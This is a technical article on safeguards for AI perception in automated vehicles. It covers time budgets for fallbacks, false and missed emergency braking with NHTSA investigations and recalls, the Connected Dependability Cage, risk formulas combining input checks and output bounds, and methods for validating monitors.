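The simplest fallback is to switch the function off, which works only if somebody else is already driving. The engineering organisation SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2 the driver supervises the car, and at Level 4 the car must reach a safe state without the driver's help. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) sets out different safety aims based on these levels. A system at Level 1 or 2 can be fail-safe, meaning that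 it may do nothing, but if it reacts, it must react correctly. From Level 3 upwards, a system must react correctly in every situation and be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working safely after a failure.

On a curve with a radius of 208 m, a car travelling at 25 m/s that suddenly stops steering reaches the lane marking after about 0.7 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel may be able to correct this, particularly if the steering support fades out gradually. A driver who is reading might need ten seconds to take over, and the car travels 250 m in that time.

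Handing over also fails if the system does not recognise that it needs help. On 17 October 2024, after crash reports, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). The preliminary stage covered about 2.4 million vehicles and ended on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem as a failure to detect degraded performance in poor visibility and to warn the driver appropriately. Without a warning, the driver has to notice the hazard alone in the same poor visibility.

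### The time budget

The vehicle must detect a fault, confirm it and complete its reaction before the hazard occurs. Suppose a check examines 20 frames per second and triggers the fallback after five failed frames in a row. The camera records the first bad frame up to 0.05 seconds after the fault begins, and the other four add 0.2 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car travels up to 5 m in these 0.25 seconds.

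If the fallback is braking at 8 m/s², a car traveling at 72 km/h needs 25 m to stop. With an obstacle exactly 25 m ahead, immediate braking would just avoid a collision. If the car travels 5 m while waiting for confirmation before it brakes, it hits the obstacle at 32 km/h.

The budget is often shorter than the time until the hazard. In the earlier lane example, a faulty steering command with a jerk of 5 m/s³ takes the car to the lane marking, 0.8 m away, in 1.0 second. But the car is already moving sideways when the correction begins, so it keeps moving towards the marking for a while. If the same jerk limit applies to the correction, a fault that lasts T seconds moves the car about 1.94 × 5 × T³ metres before it turns back, so T can be at most 0.43 seconds if the car is to stay within 0.8 m.

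| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Record five bad frames | 0.25 s |
| Calculate the result and send it to the steering | 0.05 s |
| Start the correction | 0.10 s |
| Total | 0.40 s |

The last two times are illustrative. At ten frames per second, confirming a failure over five frames would alone take 0.5 seconds and exceed the budget. The team could confirm over fewer frames, which causes more false alarms, or allow the correction a higher jerk than it allows the AI system. It could also have the vehicle release the accelerator after the first bad frame and brake only after the fifth.

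If every fifth frame passes, a rule that requires five failures in a row never starts the fallback. On the same frames, a counter that rises by one for each failed frame and falls by one for each passed frame would reach five at the seventh frame, after 0.35 seconds.

Engineers also need a rule for ending the fallback. Without one, a car at the edge of a fog bank could switch in and out of it every few frames. For instance, the haze check could reject images when the haze level is above 0.4 and accept them again only after the level has stayed below 0.3 for ten seconds.

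### Failing to brake and braking for nothing

In automatic emergency braking, a check that reduces unnecessary braking tends to increase missed braking, and vice versa. Designers of assistance systems have a reason to suppress doubtful braking, as SMIRK's did, because an attentive driver can still brake. In a car without such a driver, nobody can step in when the check suppresses a needed stop, so a second source must be able to brake.

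Under a standard that NHTSA issued in May 2024, cars must be able to avoid a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Braking at 8 m/s², a car at that speed has to start 48 m from the obstacle. A driver who swerves at 6 m/s² could still change lanes from 42 m, so the system has to brake while the driver may still be planning to steer around the obstacle. At 50 km/h, the system can wait until the car is 12 m from the obstacle, which is too late for a full lane change because that takes 21 m.

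Carmakers argue that NHTSA's automatic emergency braking standard would make cars brake unpredictably, and their association is challenging it in court, Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports. NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 360 lives a year. The standard includes tests meant to limit false activations, according to Jacob (2026), *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*.

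On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that the systems perform poorly at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Those were failures to stop, but NHTSA's defect investigations show that the same technology also brakes when there is no hazard.

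### Investigations and recalls over needless braking

NHTSA starts with a preliminary evaluation and can upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall. The longest closed case here concerned Tesla's cruise control and its driver assistance systems Autopilot and FSD, which are separate from emergency braking. NHTSA opened it on 16 February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026 without action by Tesla. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) gives the low demonstrated hazard as a reason for closing the case. The cars stayed in their lanes, drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and NHTSA found no collisions. The agency adds that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

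Tesla's data also showed some behaviour that matched its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

False emergency braking by trucks had worse consequences. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers trucks made by Daimler, which told the agency that the vast majority of false activations were brief and reduced speed by 5 mph. But NHTSA wrote that the drivers' reports that prompted the investigation ranged from slight braking to a complete stop in the travel lane. Three versions of one braking system failed at similar rates, while a competing system in the same truck models had a much lower claim rate, so the problem depends at least partly on the design and not only on difficult roads.

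Honda faces two investigations into inadvertent automatic emergency braking. The first, of the CR-V and Accord, began on 21 February 2022 with 278 complaints, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022). It later expanded from 1.7 million to 2.99 million vehicles, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. The second covers the Insight and Passport (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). A separate case concerns the Volkswagen Atlas (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*). In both Honda investigations, the company suggested that some customers did not understand the system well enough. Many customers said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. A monitor that records the sensor data each time it allows hard braking would make such disputes easier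 to settle.

Hyundai recalled its Tucson and Santa Cruz models in May 2026. TFLcar's *Hyundai Recalls More than 421,000 Tuscon, Santa Cruz Vehicles for Unintended Braking* (2026) reports that the cars could brake suddenly and earlier than drivers expect. Hyundai describes the camera software as "conservatively tuned", according to *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026). Here "conservative" means braking early, whereas *BattBee* uses the word for a high threshold that raises fewer alarms. A requirement should name the error it reduces rather than use the word "conservative".

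| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Reported crashes | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed June 2026 | NHTSA |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24, one report with a death | Engineering analysis, October 2025 | NHTSA |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 2.99 million | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 47 | Engineering analysis, 2024 | NHTSA |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis, January 2025 | NHTSA |
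| Volkswagen Atlas | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | Engineering analysis, 2024 | NHTSA |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | Recall, May 2026 | TFLcar |

These counts are not failure rates, because many are unverified complaints, they do not account for how far the vehicles drove, and NHTSA notes that complaints about Tesla coincided with media coverage. But crashes appear in about 7% of the truck reports and in none of the Tesla reports, so the number of needless interventions is a poor measure of danger. The amount of speed the vehicle loses probably matters more, which supports a limit on total speed loss like the one proposed for unconfirmed braking.

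Some cases stem from wrong settings rather than poor perception. In November 2026 Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks whose radar software lost its settings and used a mounting position further left than the real one. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the trucks could then brake for objects in the next lane. Software could have caught this fault by comparing the mounting position in use with a stored value each time the truck started.

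### The Connected Dependability Cage

Most of these systems either brake or do nothing, but the Connected Dependability Cage, developed at Clausthal University of Technology, has several levels of reduced operation. Aslam and colleagues describe two monitors. The Function Monitor compares the objects that several AI models detect within a safety zone around the car, and the hazard analysis determines how much these may differ in class, distance and size. The Anomaly Monitor checks whether the scene resembles the training data.

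| Level | Trigger | Reaction | Tested on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One AI model disagrees with the others | Exclude that model and combine the rest | No |
| 2 | The scene contains something unfamiliar | Replace all AI models with a lidar method that uses no AI | No |
| 3 | The car cannot continue safely | Make a controlled or emergency stop | Yes, emergency stop |
| 4 | The car cannot solve the problem | A remote operator changes the driving mode, steers the car or sends help | No |

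The first level needs at least three models for a majority vote, but the test car had only two. When they disagreed about the box with a picture of a car on it, the test car stopped. It also stopped for the person lying on the ground, although the design calls for switching to the lidar method in such a scene. Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately and say that they have not yet validated the switch.

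The lidar method may also struggle with that scene. It groups nearby points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. A person lying down fits an upright cylinder badly, so the fallback is safe only if the car also brakes for clusters that match no shape.

Aniculaesei and colleagues tested an earlier version on a delivery vehicle with five driving modes: full autonomous driving, limited autonomous driving, remote control, control by a driver on board, and emergency stop. Only a human safety driver could end an emergency stop. In their planned scenario, the vehicle stops at a narrow point in the road, and the remote driver selects the limited mode, which lowers the speed and shrinks the safety zone so the vehicle can pass. Leaves on the camera also trigger a stop, and someone on site has to remove them.

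On a test track, the vehicle drove towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. After the researchers had adjusted the settings, it stopped at least 1 m short. They also had to filter out stray lidar points that would have triggered needless stops. The length of such a zone follows from the time budget:

zone length = v × t + v² / (2 × b) + margin

Here v is the speed, t is the total delay and b is the braking deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, braking at 5 m/s² and a margin of 1 m, the zone is 5.8 m long at 20 km/h and 24.5 m long at 50 km/h. The longer zone has more room for stray points, so a vehicle that makes few false stops at 20 km/h may make more at 50 km/h.

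### When false alarms lead people to turn a check off

A remote operator's time limits how many false stops a fleet can have. If an operator supervises 20 cars, each car stops needlessly once an hour, and each release takes three minutes, releases take up the whole hour and leave no time for real emergencies. There would be strong pressure to approve releases without looking closely or to loosen the check.

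Drivers can switch a system off. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11717745*, the owner of a Honda Prologue reports turning off automatic braking because of the car's behaviour. This is one unverified complaint, but a hypothetical example shows how much protection could be lost. Suppose one version of a braking system stops for 95% of real obstacles, but 30% of drivers turn it off because of false alarms. A second version stops for 85%, but only 5% of drivers turn it off. Across all cars, the first would stop for about 67% of obstacles and the second for about 81%. Drivers who leave the system on may still get used to pressing the accelerator whenever it brakes, as the Tesla drivers did, and could override a needed stop.

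Engineers can also weaken a check. When SMIRK's developers switched theirs off for objects closer than 10 metres, they restored braking at short range but removed the protection against false pedestrians there. Hyundai's new software is meant to "better align with operator expectation" about when the car brakes. That is a reasonable response to the complaints, but braking later leaves less distance to stop. The team should treat any such threshold change as a change to the safety requirement and repeat the tests for both errors before releasing it.

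A requirement can also limit how people disable a check. It could specify that the driver may switch off emergency braking only while the car is stationary, that the system switches back on at the next start, and that the car records each deactivation. The manufacturer can then see which models and roads lead drivers to turn the system off. Automated driving without an attentive driver should not start while one of its checks is disabled.

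## Calculating the performance that can be claimed

A team cannot prove that a stop-sign detector is always right, but with an input check and an output bound it can more easily support a weaker claim. The claim is that the detector makes dangerous errors at no more than a stated rate on the inputs the check accepts, and that the bound keeps the harm from an error within a stated limit, for example by capping braking at 3.5 metres per second squared.

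### Fewer errors and milder errors

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the method BMW used for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It estimates how often a hazardous scenario leads to an injury by multiplying four numbers:

injuries per hour = s × b × c × i

Here s is how often the scenario occurs per hour, b is the probability that the car then behaves dangerously, c is the probability that this causes a collision, and i is the probability that the collision injures someone. An input check lowers b, while an output bound mainly lowers c and i.

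Suppose a car brakes hard needlessly once in 1,000 hours, one such event in 50 causes a collision, and one collision in 20 causes a severe injury. The rate is then one severe injury per million hours. A check that removes 90% of the false braking reduces this to one per ten million hours. Used without the check, a bound that shortens the braking, so that one event in 500 causes a collision and one collision in 100 causes a severe injury, reduces the rate to one per 50 million hours, even though the car brakes needlessly as often as before.

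*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a study by Intel and Mobileye, calculates how long false braking has to last to be dangerous. If two cars are travelling at 130 km/h and the front one brakes at 8 m/s² for one second, a severe collision is possible only if the rear car is less than 20 m behind. This supports ending unconfirmed hard braking after half a second. The study also leaves false alarms out of its motorway calculation, which is reasonable only if something ends the braking quickly, and in some of the Daimler truck reports nothing did.

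The two claims also need different evidence. The effect of a check is a statistic that depends on the test data, whereas a braking cap applies to every input, including unanticipated ones, as long as the monitor works and receives correct signals.

When a driver supervises the system, an output bound can provide most of the safety argument. In the BMW framework's example, a lane-keeping system could steer so violently that even a driver with both hands on the wheel could not correct it. A steering limiter developed to ASIL D prevents this. The driver can usually handle the weaker errors that remain, so the rest of the function might be allowed one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, a rate that a team can confirm on the road. This reasoning does not hold from Level 3 upwards, because the driver may not be watching.

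### The risk formula

The following formula gives the rate R of dangerous errors per decision:

R = [(1 − q) × e_in + q × m × e_out] × u

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of inputs outside the permitted input space | 2% |
| e_in | Dangerous error rate inside that space | 0.0001 |
| e_out | Dangerous error rate outside it | 5% |
| m | Share of outside inputs that the check misses | 10% |
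| u | Share of dangerous errors that pass the output bound | 5% |

The part in square brackets adds the errors on permitted inputs to the errors on outside inputs that the check lets through. Without a check, m is 1, and without a bound, u is 1.

| Safeguards | Calculation | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.0011 |
| Input check | 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.0002 |
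| Input check and output bound | 0.0002 × 0.05 | 0.00001 |

Without safeguards, the 2% of inputs outside the permitted space cause 91% of the dangerous errors, but with the check they cause about half. Making the check perfect would only halve R, so further improvement has to come mainly from the model or the bound. If the check also stops some of the model's errors inside the permitted space, as the earlier stop-sign requirement specifies, the team can multiply e_in by the share of those errors that the check misses.

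The factor u counts every error as either harmless or dangerous, so the team needs a measure of harm to separate the two. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) measure a false object by the total speed the car loses because of it, and a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. In two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below their thresholds for these measures. The share depends on the thresholds, and the researchers do not consider the measures a substitute for testing the whole driving system in simulation. A team that has already left harmless errors out of e_in and e_out must not remove them again through u.

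### Numbers that a test cannot supply

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) derive a similar formula, without an output bound, in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. It applies to a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. Their target is that the component misses fewer than 0.2% of signs without giving a warning, with 99.99% confidence. In a test with 100,000 images of signs, 0.2% would be 200 misses, but reaching that confidence requires fewer than 149. They then add one consideration at a time and calculate the miss rate the test must demonstrate.

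| Added consideration | Highest miss rate the test may show |
|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the intended conditions | 0.15% |
| A check detects at least 30% of the misses | 0.21% |
| A GPS check recognises 99% of trips abroad, which make up half of the outside use | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a missed sign. Under this assumption, the wrong labels cancel the entire gain from the two checks.

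The paper's calculation also assumes that the component always fails outside its intended conditions, because there are infinitely many such inputs and no test set can represent them. For the same reason, it gives no numerical credit to learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which the paper recommends only as a last line of defence. It does credit the GPS check, because the effect of that check can be estimated.

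Under these assumptions, with e_out at 100% and no credit for the check, R is 0.02 without the output bound and 0.001 with it, a hundred times the earlier result. This is too strict for conditions that a team has listed and tested, such as snow, where it can measure both m and e_out, but sensible for conditions missing from the list. Suppose the missing conditions make up 0.1% of all inputs, the check misses all of them and the model always fails on them. R before the bound is then 0.0012, slightly worse than with no check under the original assumptions. The output bound reduces R to 0.00006, because the bound does not depend on recognising the input.

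### When both safeguards fail on the same scenes

The worked example uses a u of 5%, which assumes that the bound stops the same share of errors in every scene. But spray from a lorry can mislead both the AI system and the lidar detector that has to confirm hard braking, as in the earlier example, and the input check may accept the image because the training data contained many rainy drives. If such scenes raise u to 40%, R rises from 0.00001 to 0.00008.

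Testing the check and the bound separately can miss this, because each may still meet its own requirement. The team has to measure u on the errors that got past the check. It can also use separate values of u, such as 5% for errors inside the permitted space and 40% for those outside it, which gives an R of 0.000045.

The BMW framework shows how independence between sensors can reduce the testing needed to support a performance claim. In its example, three sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. The framework estimates each failure probability as (failures + 1) / (encounters + 2), so that a sensor with no observed failures still has an estimate above zero. The results are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together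 is about 0.000011. Showing this by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

But suppose one encounter in 1,000 is in heavy spray, where each sensor fails half the time. At least two of the three sensors fail in half of these encounters, which adds 0.0005 to the failure probability and makes it almost 50 times higher. The test would probably not reveal this, because 1,000 encounters include about one in heavy spray, and the spray adds only 0.05 percentage points to each sensor's own failure rate.

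A shared cause can also affect both perception and braking. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. A calculation that averages the two effects separately will underestimate collisions. The framework therefore bases the calculation on a network of causes in which rain influences both distances.

Splitting the calculation by driving conditions is a simpler remedy. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses a separate failure estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and weights each estimate by how often that combination occurs. In the worked example, the e_in of 0.0001 could be a weighted average of 0.00005 in ordinary weather and 0.005 in heavy rain, if heavy rain makes up 1% of driving. In a region where it makes up 5%, the same model would have an e_in of about 0.0003.

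The method also assigns more uncertainty to failure estimates for combinations with fewer observations. With N observations, the uncertainty is 2 / (N + 2), which is 20% for eight observations and 0.1% for 1,998. Herd and colleagues tested the method on one object detector and left combining several components to future work.

### Errors in successive frames

Misses cluster, as the stop-sign requirement showed, so a rate per frame does not translate directly into a rate per sign. Let p be the probability that the detector misses a sign in a given frame, and r the probability that a miss is followed by another. The probability of k misses in a row, starting at that frame, is:

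p × r^(k − 1)

If a detector misses an object in 5% of frames (p) and the frames are independent, the probability of a miss directly after another miss (r) is also 5%, and five misses in a row have a probability of about one in three million. If r is 90%, that probability is 3.3%, about 100,000 times higher, even though the detector still scores 95% per frame.

The cause of an error determines how long it lasts. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car that turns left across oncoming traffic and misjudges the position of an approaching vehicle. If rain disturbs the measurements, the safety case may treat errors in different frames as independent. If the approaching vehicle's paint reflects badly, the error returns in every frame, and the car may calculate a wrong speed and turn too early.

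*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle while its perception failed from time to time. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

Counting frames can also distort a result for the whole vehicle. Oboril and colleagues ran a research lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three misses that could have caused a severe collision, lasting 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as a miss, which gives 12.1 misses an hour. Multiplying this by 19.9%, the share of motorway driving in which a miss would be dangerous, gives a severe collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting three events instead gives a severe collision about every 2.3 hours. Both figures are far worse than a production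 system would achieve, partly because the calculation assumes that every missed vehicle is standing still. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that one miss lasting 500 frames produces the same rate as 100 misses lasting five frames each.

In the risk formula, a decision should therefore be a whole event, such as the approach to one junction. If a car makes five such decisions an hour, an R of 0.00001 means one dangerous error in 20,000 hours. The same figure applied per frame, at ten frames per second, means one erroneous frame about every three hours.

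### The price in availability

Each rejected input makes the AI system briefly unavailable. The share of rejected inputs is q × (1 − m) + (1 − q) × f, where f is the false alarm rate inside the permitted space. With the values above and an f of 2%, the check rejects 3.8% of inputs, and slightly more than half of these rejections are false alarms.

Researchers describe this trade-off with two quantities from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, since the system gives no warning about an answer it has accepted. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The next table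 shows four points on an invented curve for 100,000 decisions, before any output bound is applied. It assumes that the fallback makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 decisions it takes over.

| Share accepted | Dangerous errors of the AI system | Error rate on accepted inputs | Dangerous errors of the fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 110 | 0.0011 | 0 | 110 |
| 96% | 20 | 0.00021 | 4 | 24 |
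| 90% | 15 | 0.00017 | 10 | 25 |
| 70% | 11 | 0.00016 | 30 | 41 |

As the check becomes stricter, the error rate on accepted inputs falls steeply at first because the check removes unfamiliar inputs. It then hardly falls, because the remaining errors occur on inputs that look ordinary. The total risk starts to rise again because the fallback has to take over more often. The risk formula leaves out the fallback, so a team has to add a term for it.

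The term matters even more with an output bound. If the bound lets through 5% of the AI system's errors but does nothing about the fallback's, the totals are about 5.5, 5, 11 and 31. The check then barely helps at 96% acceptance and makes the car less safe at 90%. A team should therefore choose the check's threshold with the bound and the fallback in place.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose a point on the curve. Engineers can set a maximum error rate and accept as many inputs as possible within it, or set a minimum acceptance rate and make the error rate as low as possible. The first suits a safety function, because the permitted error rate comes from the vehicle's risk target. If the model then rejects more inputs than the fallback can handle, the model has to be improved.

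Some common measures of a monitor can hide a poor trade-off between safety and availability. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines residual hazard, the danger that remains despite the monitor, and availability cost, what the system loses through needless rejections. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues measured both as shares of all images. The two checks that run before the network reduced the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, at an availability cost of 0.275.

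Per 1,000 images, the checks rejected 75 wrong results and 275 correct ones. Of the 650 results they accepted, 127 (19.5%) were wrong, compared with 20.2% without any check. Rejecting 350 images at random would have left about 131 wrong results, so the lower residual hazard came almost entirely from using the network less. A claim about accepted inputs also needs to include the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted results.

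### Dividing a vehicle-level target

To know whether an R of 0.00001 is good enough, a team has to derive the permitted value from a risk target for the whole vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 starts after this step. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it recommends deriving AI safety requirements partly from the safety requirements already allocated to the AI system. The BMW framework criticises this as an assumption that does not hold for Level 3 systems, and adds that ISO 21448 calls for dividing the vehicle-level target but is vague about how.

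The framework's own method starts with the injury rate of human drivers. In its invented example, they cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours of comparable driving, so the automated system must stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with an additional safety factor. The team then lists hazardous scenarios, such as a stopped vehicle protruding into the car's lane, and gives each a share of the total.

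| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Permitted fatal injuries from this scenario | 1 in a billion hours |
| Frequency of the scenario | Once in 50 hours |
| Probability of a collision if the car does not react | 100% |
| Probability that the collision is fatal | 10% |
| Permitted probability that the car fails to react | 1 in 2 million |

The last value is the permitted injury rate divided by the other three numbers. An R of 0.00001 per encounter would be 20 times too high. Confirming the required value by testing the whole car would take about two million encounters without a failure, so the design uses three sensor channels and brakes when two of them request it.

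Engineers measure how the channels perform on a test track, describe the errors and their shared causes statistically instead of giving each sensor a fixed error rate, and simulate the scenario many times. In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters give an estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the limit for all scenarios together. The team then examines which quantities contribute most to the risk and changes the design. If one scenario cannot meet its share of the limit, the team can, to a limited extent, give it part of another scenario's share.

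Here the risk depends mostly on the car's speed. The engineers therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the neighbouring lanes, since vehicles usually intrude from a congested lane. This limit is an output bound, whose value they set from the vehicle-level target. They reject a shorter confirmation time for the sensors because it would cause more false braking, and a lower speed limit for the whole function because drivers could then use it too rarely.

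The method answers the criticism of ISO/PAS 8800 in principle, but it needs data from a large customer fleet to estimate how often scenarios occur. It also covers only the scenarios on the list, and the framework states that no known approach can guarantee a complete list. The framework reports that BMW's system is performing as expected on the road, but gives no figures.

Oboril and colleagues offer a shorter calculation for motorway driving, which divides the permitted rate of severe collisions by 19.9%, the share of driving in which a miss would be dangerous. If one severe collision is permitted per million hours, the perception system may have at most five severe misses in that time. The calculation is useful early in a project for estimating the order of magnitude, but it assumes that misses are no more common when a miss would be dangerous than at other times. This may not hold in heavy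 rain, which makes detection harder and also causes traffic to slow down suddenly.

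## Validating that the checks and bounds work

The risk formula needs measured values for how often the input check misses an unsuitable input and how often a dangerous error passes the output bound. Tests have to supply these values, and a complete set of tests answers three separate questions:

- Did the engineers build the safeguard as specified?
- Does it stop the inputs and outputs it should stop?
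- Does the vehicle end up safe?

A haze check can reject every image above its limit, as specified, and still fail to protect the network because the limit is too high. Another check may stop nearly all errors but cause rear-end collisions because the car brakes at every alarm. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the complete system behaves correctly or fails safely.

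### Testing the safeguard against its requirement

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a pass/fail criterion for every test case of an AI component, and a suitable combination of four methods from ISO 26262: analysing the requirement, dividing the inputs into classes that the software should treat alike, testing values at the boundaries of each class, and guessing likely mistakes from experience. The same methods suit a monitor that does not use AI.

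The braking requirement proposed earlier permits up to 9 m/s² while an independent detector reports an obstacle. Otherwise, braking above 3.5 m/s² may last at most 0.5 seconds and cost at most 4 m/s in any ten seconds. Some test cases follow directly:

| Braking requested | Detector's message | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 m/s² for 5 s | No obstacle | Unchanged |
| 3.6 m/s² for 5 s | No obstacle | Unchanged for 0.5 s, then 3.5 m/s² |
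| 8 m/s² for 0.4 s, three times in 5 s | No obstacle | Full length the first time, 0.1 s the second time, then at most 3.5 m/s² |
| 10 m/s² for 2 s | Obstacle | 9 m/s² |
| 8 m/s² for 2 s | No message arrives | Not specified |

The last row shows that the requirement doesn't specify how the monitor should treat a missing message. Treating it as "no obstacle" shortens real emergency braking whenever the detector fails, while treating it as "obstacle" removes the bound whenever a cable breaks. The team has to choose before anyone can write the pass/fail criterion.

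Error guessing adds test cases that can't be derived from the limits. For example, a planner might send its braking request in g while the monitor expects m/s². The monitor would then interpret a 0.8 g emergency stop as gentle braking at 0.8 m/s² and accept it. Testers should also try missing values, negative numbers and commands that arrive late.

Testers then inject faults into the safeguard itself. Skoglund and colleagues describe permanent faults, such as stuck bits, and transient ones, in which a bit flips. Engineers can insert both kinds into a software model early in development and into the physical hardware later. One useful test of the braking bound is to freeze the detector's message at "obstacle", which would keep the wider limit in force for the rest of the journey. The age check on that message should catch the fault.

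Engineers need to test timing on the control unit that the car will use. They connect the unit to a simulator that generates the sensor signals and records the commands, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. In the earlier steering example, detection and correction took 0.40 of the available 0.43 seconds, including 0.05 seconds for calculation. If the calculation takes 0.09 seconds on a busy processor, the total is 0.44 seconds and the car can cross the lane marking even though the software is correct. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify differences between the development environment and the target hardware and evaluate their effect on safety.

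When a program generates the monitor from a written rule, testers can check the monitor against the rule directly. Yang and Wang run recorded data through the generated monitor and through a separate offline evaluation of the same rule, then check that the results agree. This finds errors in the generated code but not in the rule itself.

### Measuring what a monitor stops

To measure detection, a team needs inputs that the safeguard should stop. Skoglund and colleagues propose fault injection to test comparisons between redundant inputs and correlations between sensors, and tests based on field experience for sensor plausibility checks.

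Developers can test image checks by altering existing pictures. Dario and colleagues applied five alterations (brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and random noise) at three strengths each to their 2,212 test images of runways, which gave 33,180 altered images. These need no new labels because the runway stays in the same place. But synthetic fog may be easier or harder to recognise than real fog. Skoglund and colleagues therefore call for validating the whole process that generates synthetic data and for correlating it with real data. A team could run the haze check on real and synthetic fog of equal visibility and compare the detection rates. Altered pictures also cannot replace recordings of unfamiliar content, such as animals or flooded roads.

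Each test image has one of four outcomes. This table gives them per 1,000 unaltered images when all three of Dario and colleagues' checks ran in series:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepts | 487 | 105 |
| Monitor rejects | 311 | 97 |

The monitor stopped 97 errors, a safety gain of 9.7% of all images. The 105 errors it missed are the residual hazard, and the 311 correct results it rejected are the availability cost. The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the network's own error rate, here 20.2%. The same counts show that the monitor misses 52% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 39% of the correct results. Both forms are useful, because a monitor on a very accurate network has a small safety gain even if it catches every error.

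### What the runway experiment means for cars

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the threat they address. An operational-design-domain monitor checks whether the system is operating in the specified conditions, often using other sensors and fixed rules. An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs of error in the network's internal values or output.

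In common usage, "out-of-distribution" also covers scores based on internal values. Dario and colleagues put these scores in the model-scope group because an unusual internal value may mean either that the input is unfamiliar or that the network has misread a familiar one. This affects testing, because an out-of-distribution monitor can be working correctly when it rejects an unfamiliar image that the network handles correctly, but the same rejection counts against a model-scope monitor.

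In one aircraft dataset, only 64% of the 12,212 training images lay within the specified range of aircraft positions and attitudes, so the rest were removed. The remaining images were divided by runway between training and validation, because images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have leaked training data into the validation set.

| Checks in use | Errors stopped per 1,000 images | Correct results rejected |
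|---|---|---|
| Position and image properties | 74 | 275 |
| Position and internal features | 74 | 203 |
| Image properties and internal features | 71 | 202 |
| All three | 97 | 311 |

Adding the image-property check to the other two stops 23 more errors but rejects 108 more correct results. Adding the feature check also stops 23 more errors but rejects only 36 more correct ones, so it is the better addition on these images.

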